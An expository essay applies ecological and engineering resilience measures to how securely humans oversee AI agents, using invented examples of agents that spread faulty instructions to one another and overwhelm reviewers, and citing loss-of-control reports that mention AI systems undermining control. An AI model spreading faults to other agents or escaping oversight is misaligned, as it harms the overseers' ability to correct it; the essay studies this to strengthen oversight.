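# Engineering and ecological resilience as measures of how securely humans control AI

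## What are the two kinds of resilience, and what would they measure about human control of AI?

Ecologists use the word resilience for two different properties of a system. Engineering resilience is how fast the system returns to its normal state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is the largest disturbance it can absorb without shifting to a different regime, which is another way of operating that the system's own feedbacks maintain. A lake that clears within days of a storm has high engineering resilience. Its ecological resilience is how much fertiliser it can take before it turns green and stays green, which can't be inferred from how quickly it recovers from storms.

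These two ideas can also describe how securely people control AI systems. Human oversight means the people, tools and authority an organisation uses to notice, stop and correct what its AI systems do. Suppose a company runs a thousand AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and employs five engineers to watch them. If an engineer finds and stops an agent within four minutes when one misbehaves, the company's oversight is good when judged by speed.

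If fifty agents misbehave at once and the fault doesn't spread, five engineers can stop them all in forty minutes. But suppose each misbehaving agent passes its faulty instructions to one more agent every twenty minutes for as long as it runs. In the first twenty minutes, the engineers can stop twenty-five agents, while the fifty misbehaving agents recruit new ones at twice that rate. The engineers fall further behind, although each still stops an agent in four minutes. They can contain the fault if fewer than about twenty-five agents misbehave at once, but above that number it spreads through most of the thousand agents unless someone outside the team intervenes. The company and its figures are made up, and the definitions of resilience come from ecologists writing about forests and lakes.

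### The ball and the valley

The state of a system is the current value of the quantities an observer chooses to track. For the company, it is the number of misbehaving agents. An equilibrium is a state that the system stays in unless something disturbs it. Ecologists often picture states and equilibria using a ball on hilly ground, and *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (Meyer, 2015) explains carefully how to read this picture. The ball's horizontal position is the state. A valley bottom is a stable equilibrium, because a ball nudged off it rolls back, while a ridge top is an unstable one. A valley's basin of attraction, or basin, is the set of all positions from which the ball rolls back to the valley bottom, and the ridge is the basin edge. The company's normal valley has its bottom at zero misbehaving agents and its edge at twenty-five. A second valley, in which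 nearly all the agents misbehave, is on the other side of the ridge.

A slow variable is a background condition that changes gradually and, as it does, moves the edge of the basin. *From Metaphor to Measurement* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001) describes one in the lakes of North American farm country. When the water holds little phosphorus, oxygen stays high and iron in the sediment binds phosphorus. When the water holds a lot, algae bloom, sink and rot, which uses up the oxygen, and the sediment then releases phosphorus that feeds more algae. Clear water and turbid water are therefore two regimes. Phosphorus in the water can jump within a season, but phosphorus in the sediment, the slow variable, builds up gradually. As it does, smaller and smaller jumps are enough to turn the lake turbid. When sediment phosphorus is low, no jump is large enough to keep the lake turbid, and when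 it is high, the lake turns turbid without any jump.

In the invented company, staffing could play the same role as the sediment. If two of the five engineers leave, the edge drops from twenty-five misbehaving agents to fifteen. If twenty agents are misbehaving that day, the company is suddenly on the wrong side of the edge, even though a single agent still takes four minutes to stop. *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) makes the general point that a system can end up across a threshold because either the system or the threshold has moved.

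The picture is misleading if taken too literally. As Meyer points out, the imagined ball has no momentum, so it doesn't gather speed and overshoot as a real ball would. Its speed at each point depends only on the slope there, so it slows as it nears the bottom. A system with two or more variables may also cycle, which the picture can't show because no surface lets a ball roll downhill around a loop forever. With three or more variables, hardly anyone can draw the surface. Disturbances come from outside the model, so the landscape shows what follows a push but not how likely the push is. Each of these gaps matters for oversight, which has many variables and long delays. For example, a company that shuts down every agent after a scare and then restarts them all in a rush is overshooting, which a ball without momentum can't do.

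### One word, two definitions

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the ecologist C. S. Holling drew the distinction under other names. He used "stability" for a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. He used "resilience" only for persistence, the ability to absorb change and still maintain the same relationships between populations.

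Holling based his case for separating the two kinds of resilience on systems that have much of one and little of the other. The spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canadian forests, had six outbreaks between the early 1700s and the time he wrote, and was exceedingly rare in between. Each outbreak killed much of the mature balsam fir, which kept the fir from crowding out the spruce and birch, and then the fir grew back. The insect numbers were very unstable, yet the community of species persisted through every outbreak, and Holling argued that it persisted because of the fluctuations. He also cited thirty years of Canadian records on forest insects, in which populations in harsh climates swung widely but survived extremes, while those in mild climates held steadier but coped less well with a bad year. These records show that a population can have much of one kind of resilience and little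 of the other, but because they compare regions and don't come from an experiment, they are weaker evidence that steadiness causes fragility.

Holling also drew a landscape, but unlike the plain valley, his was a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. The gap represents a prey population too small to breed. Because predator and prey numbers oscillate, a population that starts high on the side of the bowl can swing out through the gap, so the region from which a population will safely return is smaller than the bowl.

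Meyer quotes the ecologist Stuart Pimm's 1984 definition of resilience as how fast a system's variables return towards equilibrium after a perturbation. This is usually measured by return time, the time a small deviation takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. The inverse of return time is the return rate. Pimm's "resilience" is thus close to Holling's "stability", so the same forest can be described as highly resilient in one literature and barely resilient in the other.

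*Return times and resilience*, an appendix to a 1997 ecology paper, explains why confusing the two kinds of resilience is a practical problem. Close to an equilibrium, return time hardly depends on the size of the push, and someone who assumed from this that large pushes fade as reliably as small ones would never see a need for precautions. The appendix also shows that a system can recover very quickly near its equilibrium and very slowly near its edge. In the invented company, one misbehaving agent is gone in four minutes. When there are twenty-four, the engineers stop twenty-five in twenty minutes, but about twenty-four new ones appear in that time, so the total falls by roughly one.

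Holling (1996) gave the two properties their present names in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. He included both resistance to disturbance and speed of return in engineering resilience, but the term now usually means only speed of return. He linked engineering resilience to engineers' wish for fail-safe design, and ecological resilience to a search for "safe-fail" design. Designers of fail-safe systems, in this sense, try to prevent failure, and they value efficiency, constancy and predictability. Designers of safe-fail systems assume that something unforeseen will go wrong and try to make sure the whole system survives it. For the company, a better filter on the instructions that agents receive would be a fail-safe measure. A rule that no agent may instruct more than three others would be safe-fail, because it limits the damage from whatever gets past the filter.

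The two kinds of resilience reflect a factual disagreement about whether a system has more than one stable regime. If it has only one, it always returns there, and Holling observes that resilience can then be measured only near the equilibrium, for example by return time. His own cases, including fisheries and grasslands managed for steady yields, persuaded him that natural systems have several. Ecological resilience likewise has something to measure in AI oversight only if oversight has more than one stable regime. In the company, the recruiting of new agents created the second regime. Without it, there was no threshold to cross, and only the forty-minute recovery time could be measured.

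### Basin width and present margin

Walker and colleagues divided ecological resilience into four aspects. Latitude is the most a system can change before it loses the ability to recover, and corresponds to the width of the basin. Resistance is how hard the system is to move. Precariousness is how close the present state is to a threshold. Panarchy, their word for linked cycles of change at several scales, covers the influence of events above and below the scale under study. For example, farming practices across a district reshape the landscape of a single lake.

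Latitude, the width of the basin, is easy to confuse with precariousness, which also depends on the system's current state. The company's latitude is twenty-five agents. When eighteen agents are already misbehaving, the latitude is still twenty-five, but seven more are enough to tip the system over. Seven is the margin, the distance from the present state to the nearest point of the basin's edge, and a small margin is what Walker and colleagues mean by high precariousness. A manager who knows only the latitude cannot tell how close the system is to tipping. Hiring engineers widens the basin, whereas clearing the backlog moves the system away from the edge.

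The words "nearest point" in that definition matter when a system has several variables. Meyer notes that a basin may extend without limit in one direction and end abruptly in another, so its width or area is infinite even though it protects the system poorly. Oversight could plausibly be like this. A company might cope with any number of agents that make clerical errors, but only a very few that alter the engineers' access rights.

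A system can survive with a small margin if it is strongly regulated. Walker and colleagues give the example of human body temperature, whose best value is very close to the lethal one. The body is precarious but also highly resistant, because evolution has given it powerful temperature regulation. They warn against expecting the same of young systems. Managed fisheries, for example, have had little time to develop similar safeguards, and many have collapsed. Oversight of AI agents is newer still, so it seems unwise to assume that strong safeguards have developed wherever the margin is small.

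Meyer disputes Walker and colleagues' identification of resistance with the steepness of the valley's sides, because a push comes from outside the landscape and the slope need not determine how far it carries the system. In a forest fire, for example, the traits that keep plants from burning are distinct from the traits that help them regrow. Steepness matters when pushes come one after another, because it determines how far the system recovers between them. This qualifies Holling's contrast, because speed of return then contributes to ecological resilience. If five agents misbehave every half-hour, engineers who need four minutes for each can deal with them all before the next five. A much slower team would start every round with agents left over from the last, and the system could reach the valley's edge through a series of shocks that would each have been harmless alone.

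### What control means, and what losing it means

Applying these ideas to AI requires saying what should be resilient, and "control" is ambiguous. Much of the literature treats it as the ability to constrain AI systems, so people lose control when their oversight no longer keeps an AI system within bounds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In its example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. The definition also requires that the outcome not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, even though it comes reliably.

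The two accounts lead to different conclusions about some cases. Chin and colleagues mention courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence. Such a court loses some of its ability to reach sound judgments, yet no AI system has gained control of anything, and each program may have done exactly what its user asked. The court has lost some control on the goals view, even though little has gone wrong with the AI on the constraint view. Conversely, an agent might escape its operator's restrictions for an hour while everyone involved still achieves nearly everything they set out to do.

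On this account, control comes in degrees and depends on who holds it and at what level. Chin and colleagues separate strategic goals, which are long-term and often vague, from the tactical goals that serve them and the operational goals that carry out the tactics. For the invented company, stopping a particular agent is operational, deciding which tasks agents may do without approval is tactical, and deciding how far the business should depend on agents is strategic. The company can have control at one level and lack it at another. Its managers can also be in control while its customers, whose data the agents handle, are not.

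Their account also requires a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, which is close to the noticing, stopping and correcting of human oversight. The loop needs enough capacity for the disturbances it meets, a condition the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby named requisite variety. Chin and colleagues illustrate it with a heating system that copes with mild weather but lacks the power for a blizzard. Many small disturbances arriving together can also overwhelm a system, as fifty agents overwhelm five engineers. A shortage of capacity is not by itself a basin edge, because the weak heater warms the room again when the blizzard ends. The room stays cold after the storm only if the pipes have frozen and burst.

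Under the constraint view, one can count the agents stopped and the minutes elapsed, whereas Chin and colleagues deliberately leave "plausible" and "reliable" to be settled case by case. Human oversight is therefore easier to measure. Chin and colleagues' account is still useful for specifying whose oversight it is, at what level, and for which goals.

Loss of control also needs a definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The condition about regaining control connects this definition to ecology, because it describes a system that does not come back by itself, like a ball that has rolled into another valley. But the definition does not require feedbacks that hold the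 new state in place, so calling loss of control a "regime" adds the hypothesis that such feedbacks exist.

Meyer's account of how regimes change parallels the phrase "extremely costly or impossible". Some shifts reverse as soon as the old conditions return. Others are hysteretic, meaning that conditions must go well past their old values before the system recovers, and some are irreversible because no attainable conditions would bring it back. A hysteretic shift could occur at the company if its two engineers left while twenty agents were misbehaving, and the number had climbed to forty by the time the company rehired them. Rehiring them would return the edge to twenty-five, but the company would still be beyond it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Bengio definition and bases its classification of incidents on the same distinction between costly and impossible recovery.

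*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead describes the condition as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". This covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. Passive ceding would look more like the slow movement of an edge than like a shock, so a measure built only around sudden attacks would miss it. The Consensus also reports that today's systems use limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios, but it distinguishes evidence of these component abilities from evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control. Researchers must therefore use scenarios and models to study what lies beyond the edge, whereas ecologists can observe turbid lakes directly.

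### Resilience of what, to what

Carpenter and colleagues argued that to measure resilience, one must first specify resilience "of what to what", meaning which configuration should persist, which disturbances it should withstand and over what time scale. Changing the time scale can reverse the conclusion. In their example, iron axes probably helped early farming societies persist for a time by letting them clear more forest. Once too much forest had gone, leaving fields fallow could no longer keep the soil fertile, so the resilience gained in one period reduced resilience in the next.

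Resilience also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, because one place can borrow resilience from another. Carpenter and colleagues observe that a region in drought can survive on supplies from the state, but if many regions need help at the same time, the state's own resilience may be in doubt. Similarly, an oversight team can call in engineers from elsewhere during a crisis, but few of them would be available if a fault in a widely used model struck every company at once.

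A resilient state isn't necessarily a good one. Carpenter and colleagues list polluted water supplies and dictatorships among the states that can be highly resilient. A regime in which humans have lost control of AI could be resilient too, which is one way to read "extremely costly". Anyone measuring resilience therefore needs to specify the desired regime, which here is working human oversight.

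For the invented company, a usable specification would be that its five on-call engineers oversee the operation of a thousand agents for one night without outside help, while a stated number of agents misbehave at once and recruit others at a stated rate. Engineering resilience is then how quickly the engineers bring the number of misbehaving agents back to zero after a small upset. Ecological resilience is the largest simultaneous outbreak from which they can still do so. Neither figure would apply at the strategic level. If the company could no longer run its business with the agents switched off, its directors would have lost the ability to choose to do without them, even if its engineers passed the operational test every night.

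## How are return speed and basin width calculated?

Calculating either kind of resilience requires a rule, x′ = f(x), that gives the system's rate of change x′ in every state x. For the invented company, x is the number of misbehaving agents. Each one recruits another every twenty minutes on average, so recruiting adds x/20 agents a minute. Stopping an agent takes an engineer four minutes, so the team removes x/4 agents a minute while five or fewer are misbehaving. Above five, every engineer is busy and the team removes a constant 5/4 a minute. The net rate is therefore −x/5 up to five agents and x/20 − 5/4 above that. It is zero at x = 0 and again at x = 25, which is the edge of the basin.

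### Small shocks

Most rules are curves, and the equations they give are usually too hard to solve exactly. Linearisation replaces the curve near an equilibrium with the straight line that touches it there. If λ is the slope of that line, a small deviation of size y changes at the rate λy, so its size after time t is its starting size multiplied by e^(λt). When λ is negative, the deviation shrinks to 1/e of its starting size (the 37% that defines return time) after a time of −1/λ.

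The company's slope at zero is −1/5 per minute, so its return time is five minutes. This is longer than the four minutes needed to stop one agent, because agents keep recruiting until someone stops them. The return time doesn't depend on the size of the team, so losing two engineers would move the basin's edge without changing the return time.

A system with several variables has many slopes, each measuring how one variable affects its own rate of change or another's. The Jacobian is the square table (matrix) of these slopes at the equilibrium. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which deviations grow or shrink along certain directions. If an eigenvalue is complex, the deviation spirals, and only the real part affects its size. A deviation that combines several of these directions eventually fades at the rate of its slowest component. *Computing resilience measures in dynamical systems* (Morr,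 Kuehn and Datseris, 2026) therefore gives the return time as −1/λ, where λ is now the largest real part of any eigenvalue.

Before the slowest component takes over, the deviation can behave differently and may even grow. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of Dynamical Systems*, compare systems of two variables in which the first fades at rate 2 and the second at rate 1, so the return time is always 1. The first variable feeds the second with strength 5 in one system and strength 1 in another. If the first variable is pushed by one unit and the second is left alone, the second variable in the strongly linked system peaks at 1.25 after about 0.7 units of time, which is further from normal than the first ever was. In the weakly linked system, it peaks at 0.25.

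Reactivity measures this early behaviour. It is the fastest rate at which any small deviation can initially grow, relative to its size. To calculate it, one averages the Jacobian with its mirror image across the diagonal and takes the largest eigenvalue of the result. The strongly linked system has a reactivity of about 1.05, so some deviations grow before they shrink. The weakly linked system has a reactivity of −0.79, so every deviation starts shrinking at once. In oversight, the first variable might be the number of misbehaving agents and the second the number of records they have corrupted. Corrupted records could keep accumulating while the number of agents was already falling, and a long-run return rate would not show this.

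*Resilience, reactivity and variability* (2015) cautions that reactivity describes the first instant of a recovery and return time its distant end, so the two together can't be expected to describe everything in between. Krakovská and colleagues' third system has the same return time and reactivity as the strongly linked one but recovers along a different course, so they also calculate the maximal amplification, the largest multiple of its original size that a deviation can reach.

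The choice of measure can change which system ranks as more resilient. Krakovská and colleagues cite simulations of phosphorus in northern lakes in which −1/λ ranked a food web dominated by plankton-eating fish as more resilient than one dominated by fish-eating fish. The order reversed when the researchers added up the deviation over the whole recovery and divided the total by the initial deviation.

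### Large shocks

None of these figures shows where the basin's edge is, because the Jacobian describes only the area right around the equilibrium. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (Lundström, 2018) illustrates this with three balls resting on stands that have the same shape near the ball, so every local measure ranks them as equally resilient. The second stand has the smallest basin, but the third ball is the easiest to knock off because it rests close to one edge of a larger basin.

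The distance to threshold is the distance from a system's equilibrium to the nearest edge of its basin. It can shrink while the basin widens. In an example from Krakovská and colleagues, x′ = x(x − 1/ε)(x + ε), the stable equilibrium is at zero and the basin's edges are at −ε and 1/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 widens the basin from 10.1 to about 100 but shrinks the distance to threshold from 0.1 to 0.01. The return time doesn't change, because the slope at zero is −1 in both cases.

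If shocks can only push this system upwards, the edge at −ε is irrelevant and the distance to threshold makes the system look far less safe than it is. Morr and colleagues account for this with the minimal critical shock, which is the smallest shock that could occur and would stop the system from returning. If the system returns from every shock that could occur, they set the value to infinity.

Any such distance depends on how one compares the variables. Lundström suggests using the energy of the push for machines and the proportional change in biomass for populations. Oversight has no obvious common unit, so someone would have to decide how many clerical errors make a shock as large as one change to the engineers' access rights. That decision could change which point on the edge is nearest.

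In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) proposed measuring the basin by its basin stability, the probability that a system returns after a random shock drawn from a stated range. It equals ∫ 1_B(x) ρ(x) dx, where ρ(x) is the probability density of landing at x after the shock, and 1_B(x) is 1 inside the basin and 0 outside.

Few basins have a known formula, so researchers estimate the integral by Monte Carlo, or repeated random sampling. They draw N starting states from the chosen range, simulate each until it is clear where it ends up, and divide the number that return by N. If the true basin stability is S, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/N), which is below 0.023 for 500 trials. In *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) note that this error doesn't depend on the number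 of variables in the system. They also found that the method fails for "riddled" basins, in which every point has points of another basin arbitrarily close by. Estimates for these basins varied by up to 50% with the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

A more ordinary problem is that the trials can miss rare failures. If one shock in a thousand is fatal, 500 trials will include no fatal shocks about 61% of the time, and the estimated basin stability will then be exactly 1.

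*Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) notes that the range of shocks has to come from outside the calculation. The choice of range can determine the result. Suppose the company faces an outbreak of one to fifty agents, with each size equally likely. It recovers from outbreaks of up to twenty-four, so its basin stability is 0.48. With the same engineers and the same recovery limit, the figure is 0.8 if outbreaks never exceed thirty and 1 if they never exceed twenty.

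Basin stability measures how well a system withstands the average shock, whereas the distance to threshold and the minimal critical shock measure how well it withstands the worst. Krakovská and colleagues give the example of a basin shaped like a flower with seven petals, with the equilibrium in the middle and gaps between the petals that reach almost to the centre. A random shock has a good chance of leaving the system inside a petal, but a tiny shock towards a gap pushes it out of the basin. An attacker would look for such a gap in an oversight system, so high basin stability gives little assurance against deliberate attacks.

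Sampling is also less reliable for the worst case. Lundström estimates the smallest dangerous shock as the smallest sampled shock from which the system failed to return. If the sample missed a smaller one, the estimate is too large. So if the simulations are accurate, any error makes the system look safer than it is.

The two kinds of measure can favour opposite designs. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 coupled oscillators, which have to keep in step much as the generators in a power grid do. More random wiring improved the networks' synchronisability, a measure based on linearisation near the synchronous state. But it also made their basin stability fall exponentially, so they were less likely to regain that state after a large shock.

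A return that takes too long may be useless in practice. Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, introduced finite-time basin stability, the probability that a system gets back close to its equilibrium within a stated time. Under the company's rule, the engineers need about 14 minutes to bring an outbreak of fifteen agents down to five, 28 minutes for an outbreak of twenty, and an hour for one of twenty-four. With a half-hour limit, they succeed only with outbreaks of up to twenty, so for outbreaks of one to fifty, basin stability falls from 0.48 without the limit to 0.40 with it. Either faster work or a wider basin would raise the finite-time figure, so a change in it doesn't show which of them has changed. The time limit also matters when shocks repeat, because even a basin stability of 1 covers only one shock at a time.

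### Five species, two rankings

Krakovská and colleagues applied many of these measures to a standard population model with an Allee effect, which means that individuals fare worse when the population is sparse. The model is

x′ = r·x(1 − x)(x/L − 1),

where x is the population as a share of what the environment can support, r is the growth rate and L is a threshold between 0 and 1. Growth is zero at x = 0, x = L and x = 1. Between L and 1 every factor is positive, so the population climbs back to 1. Below L the last factor is negative and the population dies out. The basin edge is therefore at L, and the distance from the healthy equilibrium to the threshold is 1 − L.

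To find the return rate, let y = x − 1 be a small deviation from the healthy equilibrium. Then (1 − x) equals −y, x is close to 1, and (x/L − 1) is close to (1 − L)/L. The rate of change of y is therefore about −r(1 − L)/L times y, so the return rate is r(1 − L)/L.

The table gives the results for the five species that Krakovská and colleagues compared. The last column gives the largest constant loss, such as from fishing, that a healthy population can sustain without collapsing. This loss equals the highest value of x′ between L and 1.

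| Species | r | L | Return rate | Return time | Distance to threshold | Largest steady loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 0.27 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.28 |

Species 5 returns fastest and has the narrowest margin, while species 1 returns slowest and has the widest. A sudden loss of half the population would wipe out species 5, but species 1 would recover from it. But species 3 both returns faster and has a wider margin than species 4. Species 3 also withstands the largest steady loss. Every species except species 4 came first on at least one of the measures that Krakovská and colleagues calculated.

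This is because r multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation. Doubling r makes the population change twice as fast, but it still passes through the same states and ends in the same place. Growth is zero at x = L whatever r is, so the threshold does not move. Once the population has fallen below L, a higher r only makes it go extinct sooner.

L affects both measures in the same direction. If all five species had r = 1, their return rates would be 4.0, 2.3, 1.5, 0.7 and 0.4, and the species with the widest margin would also return fastest. The rankings conflict in the example because r rises twentyfold from species 1 to species 5, which more than offsets the effect of the higher threshold. The parameters are illustrative, so the example proves that the two rankings can conflict but not that they usually do.

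A partial remedy is to divide the return rate by r. This leaves (1 − L)/L, which depends only on the threshold and ranks the species in the same order as their margins. *Accounting for effects of growth rate when measuring ecological stability* takes a related approach to field comparisons. It uses models and empirical data to show that measured resilience varies with how fast organisms grow, and it proposes "intrinsic" measures that are meant to depend less on growth rate.

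Such a correction works only if the return rate carries some information about the edge, which it may not. In Menck and colleagues' simplified model of the Amazon, forest grows back only where tree cover exceeds a critical level, and a drier climate raises that level. The return rate is the trees' growth rate minus their death rate, and in this model that difference doesn't depend on dryness. Drying can therefore move the edge all the way up to the forest's equilibrium without lengthening the return time. Such a lengthening, called critical slowing down, precedes some kinds of tipping point.

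### Many measures tracked together

Morr and colleagues wrote open-source software that estimates local and large-shock measures together and tracks them as conditions change. They tried it on three models that each lose a regime as one parameter varies, and sampled 100,000 starting states at every parameter value.

In a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, the measures largely agreed. As the inflow of fresh water approached the level at which the present circulation disappears, return time and reactivity rose, while the minimal critical shock and basin stability fell. The median time to recover from large shocks also rose at first, but it dropped sharply just before the inflow reached that level. Morr and colleagues suggest that the starting states with the longest recoveries had by then fallen outside the shrinking basin, so the median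 included only the states that recovered quickly.

The measures agreed less in a predator-prey model. The regime in which both species survive changes from a steady state to a repeating cycle when the prey's Allee threshold reaches about 0.398, and it collapses at about 0.423. Return time rose before the first change, but −1/λ as Morr and colleagues use it applies only to steady states, so it could not be used between that change and the collapse. In that interval, the median recovery time from large shocks fell abruptly, even though the collapse was close. Basin stability declined but was still above zero when the regime collapsed, and Morr and colleagues judge it an unreliable indicator of collapse in this system.

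The last model, a simplified atmosphere, has coexisting steady, cyclic and chaotic regimes. The chaotic regime's basin stability rose before the regime disappeared. Morr and colleagues could calculate the local measures only for the steady regime, and these measures changed smoothly throughout, with no sign of the disappearance.

Morr and colleagues found no general law for how the measures behave as a regime ends. Three models are too few to show which measure fails most often, but they do show that none of these measures is reliable alone. A falling recovery time is especially ambiguous, because recovery time fell shortly before a collapse in two of the models.

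All three models have only two or three variables. The number of starting states needed to map a basin grows exponentially with the number of variables. This affects the minimal critical shock most, because some of the sampled states must be near the closest point of the basin's edge. Basin stability needs fewer samples, though each still requires a simulation. For systems with many variables, Morr and colleagues recommend first reducing the model to fewer variables, or leaving out those that aren't involved when the system leaves the basin.

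## Why can a fast-recovering control system sit close to its edge?

A system uses only part of its capacity to correct itself when it recovers from a small upset, but it may need all of that capacity to recover from a large one. The five species compared earlier had different parameters, but a limit on capacity makes the two measures differ within a single system, as it did in the invented company with five engineers. A general equation for such a limit shows which features of oversight determine how fast it recovers and which determine where its edge lies.

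### Reviewers with a limited capacity

Consider an office whose AI agents keep customer records, and whose human reviewers correct the agents' mistakes. Let x be the number of faulty records that nobody has corrected yet. It changes at the rate

x′ = b + a·x − min(k·x, c).

Here b is the steady inflow of new faults per hour. The growth rate a covers faults that cause more faults, as when an agent copies a wrong address into other records. The last term is the number of faults the reviewers correct each hour, which is k·x up to a maximum of c, where k is the strength of their response. The office, the equation and the numbers are invented for illustration.

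The reviewers keep up as long as x is below c/k. In that range x′ = b − (k − a)x, so the backlog settles at b/(k − a). A small deviation from that level shrinks at the rate k − a, which gives a return time of 1/(k − a). Above c/k every reviewer is busy and x′ = b + a·x − c. The edge is where this rate is zero, at x = (c − b)/a, and its position doesn't depend on k. Beyond the edge, new faults appear faster than the team can correct them, however strongly it responds.

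The table gives four versions of the office. In all of them a is 0.1, so each faulty record produces another every ten hours on average.

| k | c | b | Normal backlog | Return time (hours) | Edge | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| 2.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 200 | 200 |
| 2.1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 2.1 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 0.5 | 20 | 11 |

If k rises from 0.3 to 2.1, the reviewers correct a typical fault after about half an hour instead of more than three hours. The return time falls from 5 hours to 0.5, but the edge stays at 200. If three-quarters of the team left, c might fall to 5, which would lower the edge to 50 without slowing recovery from small upsets.

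In the last row the team is at full strength but busy. Eighteen new faults arrive every hour and produce further faults, so the reviewers correct 18.9 an hour out of a possible 20. The return time is still half an hour, but it now applies only while the backlog is below c/k, or about 9.5, which is less than one record above normal. If five extra faults appeared at once, the team would need about 5.6 hours to get back to that level. If more than eleven appeared, it would never get back. If the inflow rose to about 19 an hour, the normal backlog and the edge would meet and the office would have no stable state, yet the return time would stay at half an hour until then.

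Recovery from a large shock takes much longer than the return time suggests, even with no inflow. While the reviewers are working at full capacity, the distance between the backlog and the edge grows exponentially at rate a, so it grows slowly when it starts small. With k = 2.1, c = 20 and b = 0, a backlog of 100 takes 10·ln(190.5/100) ≈ 6.4 hours to fall to 9.5, where capacity stops limiting the reviewers. A backlog of 190 takes 10·ln(190.5/10) ≈ 29.5 hours. The slower team, with k = 0.3, would take about 35.6 hours to reduce a backlog of 190 to the same level. Making the return time ten times shorter therefore shortens recovery from this shock by only 17%.

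A stronger response can still widen the margin when faults arrive steadily, because it keeps the normal backlog small. With b = 10, raising k from 0.3 to 2.1 leaves the edge at 100 but cuts the normal backlog from 50 to 5, so the margin grows from 50 to 95. No value of k could raise the margin above 100. Some improvements raise both k and c. If the company's engineers learned to stop an agent in two minutes instead of four, they would stop twice as many per hour. The return time would fall from 5 minutes to about 2.2, and the edge would move from 25 agents to 50. An alarm that brings people to a fault sooner but doesn't speed up the correction raises only k.

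As with the company's recruiting agents, the edge exists only because faults cause further faults. If a were zero, even a backlog of 1,000 would clear in about fifty hours. The equation has no upper limit on x, so it gives the position of the edge but doesn't describe the regime beyond it.

### Motors, aircraft and a reactor

Control engineers have studied the same limit in machines. An actuator, the part of a control system that acts on the world, such as a motor or valve, saturates when it reaches the most it can do. *Ball on a Beam* (Aoustin and Formal'skii, 2010) analyses a motor that tilts a beam to keep a ball balanced at the beam's middle. Near the balance point, the motion has one unstable part, y, which follows y′ = λy + d·u, where λ is its growth rate, u is the motor's voltage and d is the effect of each volt. If the voltage can't exceed u₀, the ball returns only when the size of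 y is below |d|·u₀/λ. This is the control limit divided by the growth rate, the same formula that gives the office's edge when b is zero.

The strength of the motor's response, which engineers call its gain, doesn't appear in that formula. Aoustin and Formal'skii show that any gain strong enough to stabilise the ball gives the same basin, and that no other way of using the same voltage gives a larger one. With a 19-volt limit, the motor could stabilise a 200-gram ball starting at rest on a level beam only if the ball was within 6.8 centimetres of the middle. At that distance, the ball's weight turns the beam as hard as the motor can at full voltage. Adding friction at the joint made the system settle faster but didn't change this limit. The proof covers only a linearised version of the motion, but simulations of the full equations gave the same limit.

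Control theorists call this problem *saturated feedback stabilizability*. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) includes a proof for a simple one-variable system that diverges when left alone. If the control has any upper limit, no controller can bring the system back exponentially from every starting point, although one can if the control is unlimited.

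Extra speed may even do harm when a controller has several deviations to handle. In *Control with exponentially decaying Lyapunov functions*, Buhl and Lohmann (2009) studied controllers whose only setting is the rate at which deviations should decay. When the controller alters only one unstable deviation, a faster setting leaves the basin unchanged. When it alters more than one, every increase in speed shrinks the region from which their method guarantees a return. The true basin may be larger than that region and does not necessarily shrink with it.

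In their two-variable example, one deviation grows if left alone and the other fades. A fast controller also speeds up the fading one, which probably uses some of the limited effort that the growing one needs. Similarly, if the office's reviewers spent half their time on faults that never spread, they could correct only ten spreading faults an hour instead of twenty, and the edge would fall from 200 to 100. Buhl and Lohmann reduce this trade-off by using a slow setting far from the target and faster ones closer in. In a simulated submarine, this cut the time to get within 0.1 metres of the intended depth from 989 seconds to 703.

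*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, describes unstable systems under limited control as "only locally stable", meaning that they return to normal only from states close enough to it. One of its examples is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, without automatic control, a deviation in the aircraft's pitch would grow almost threefold every sixth of a second. In a simulation with one controller, the aircraft followed small commands, though with a large overshoot. Larger commands made the control surfaces move as fast as they could, and commands only slightly larger than those sent the aircraft out of control.

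The Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing in 1989 after unstable oscillations in which its actuators saturated. Its engineers redesigned the controls, but a second accident with similar causes followed in 1993 before another redesign succeeded. The X-29, however, completed 374 test flights without incident. A system can evidently operate close to its edge for years if its operators know where the edge is and keep disturbances small. Stein therefore recommends limiting what pilots can command.

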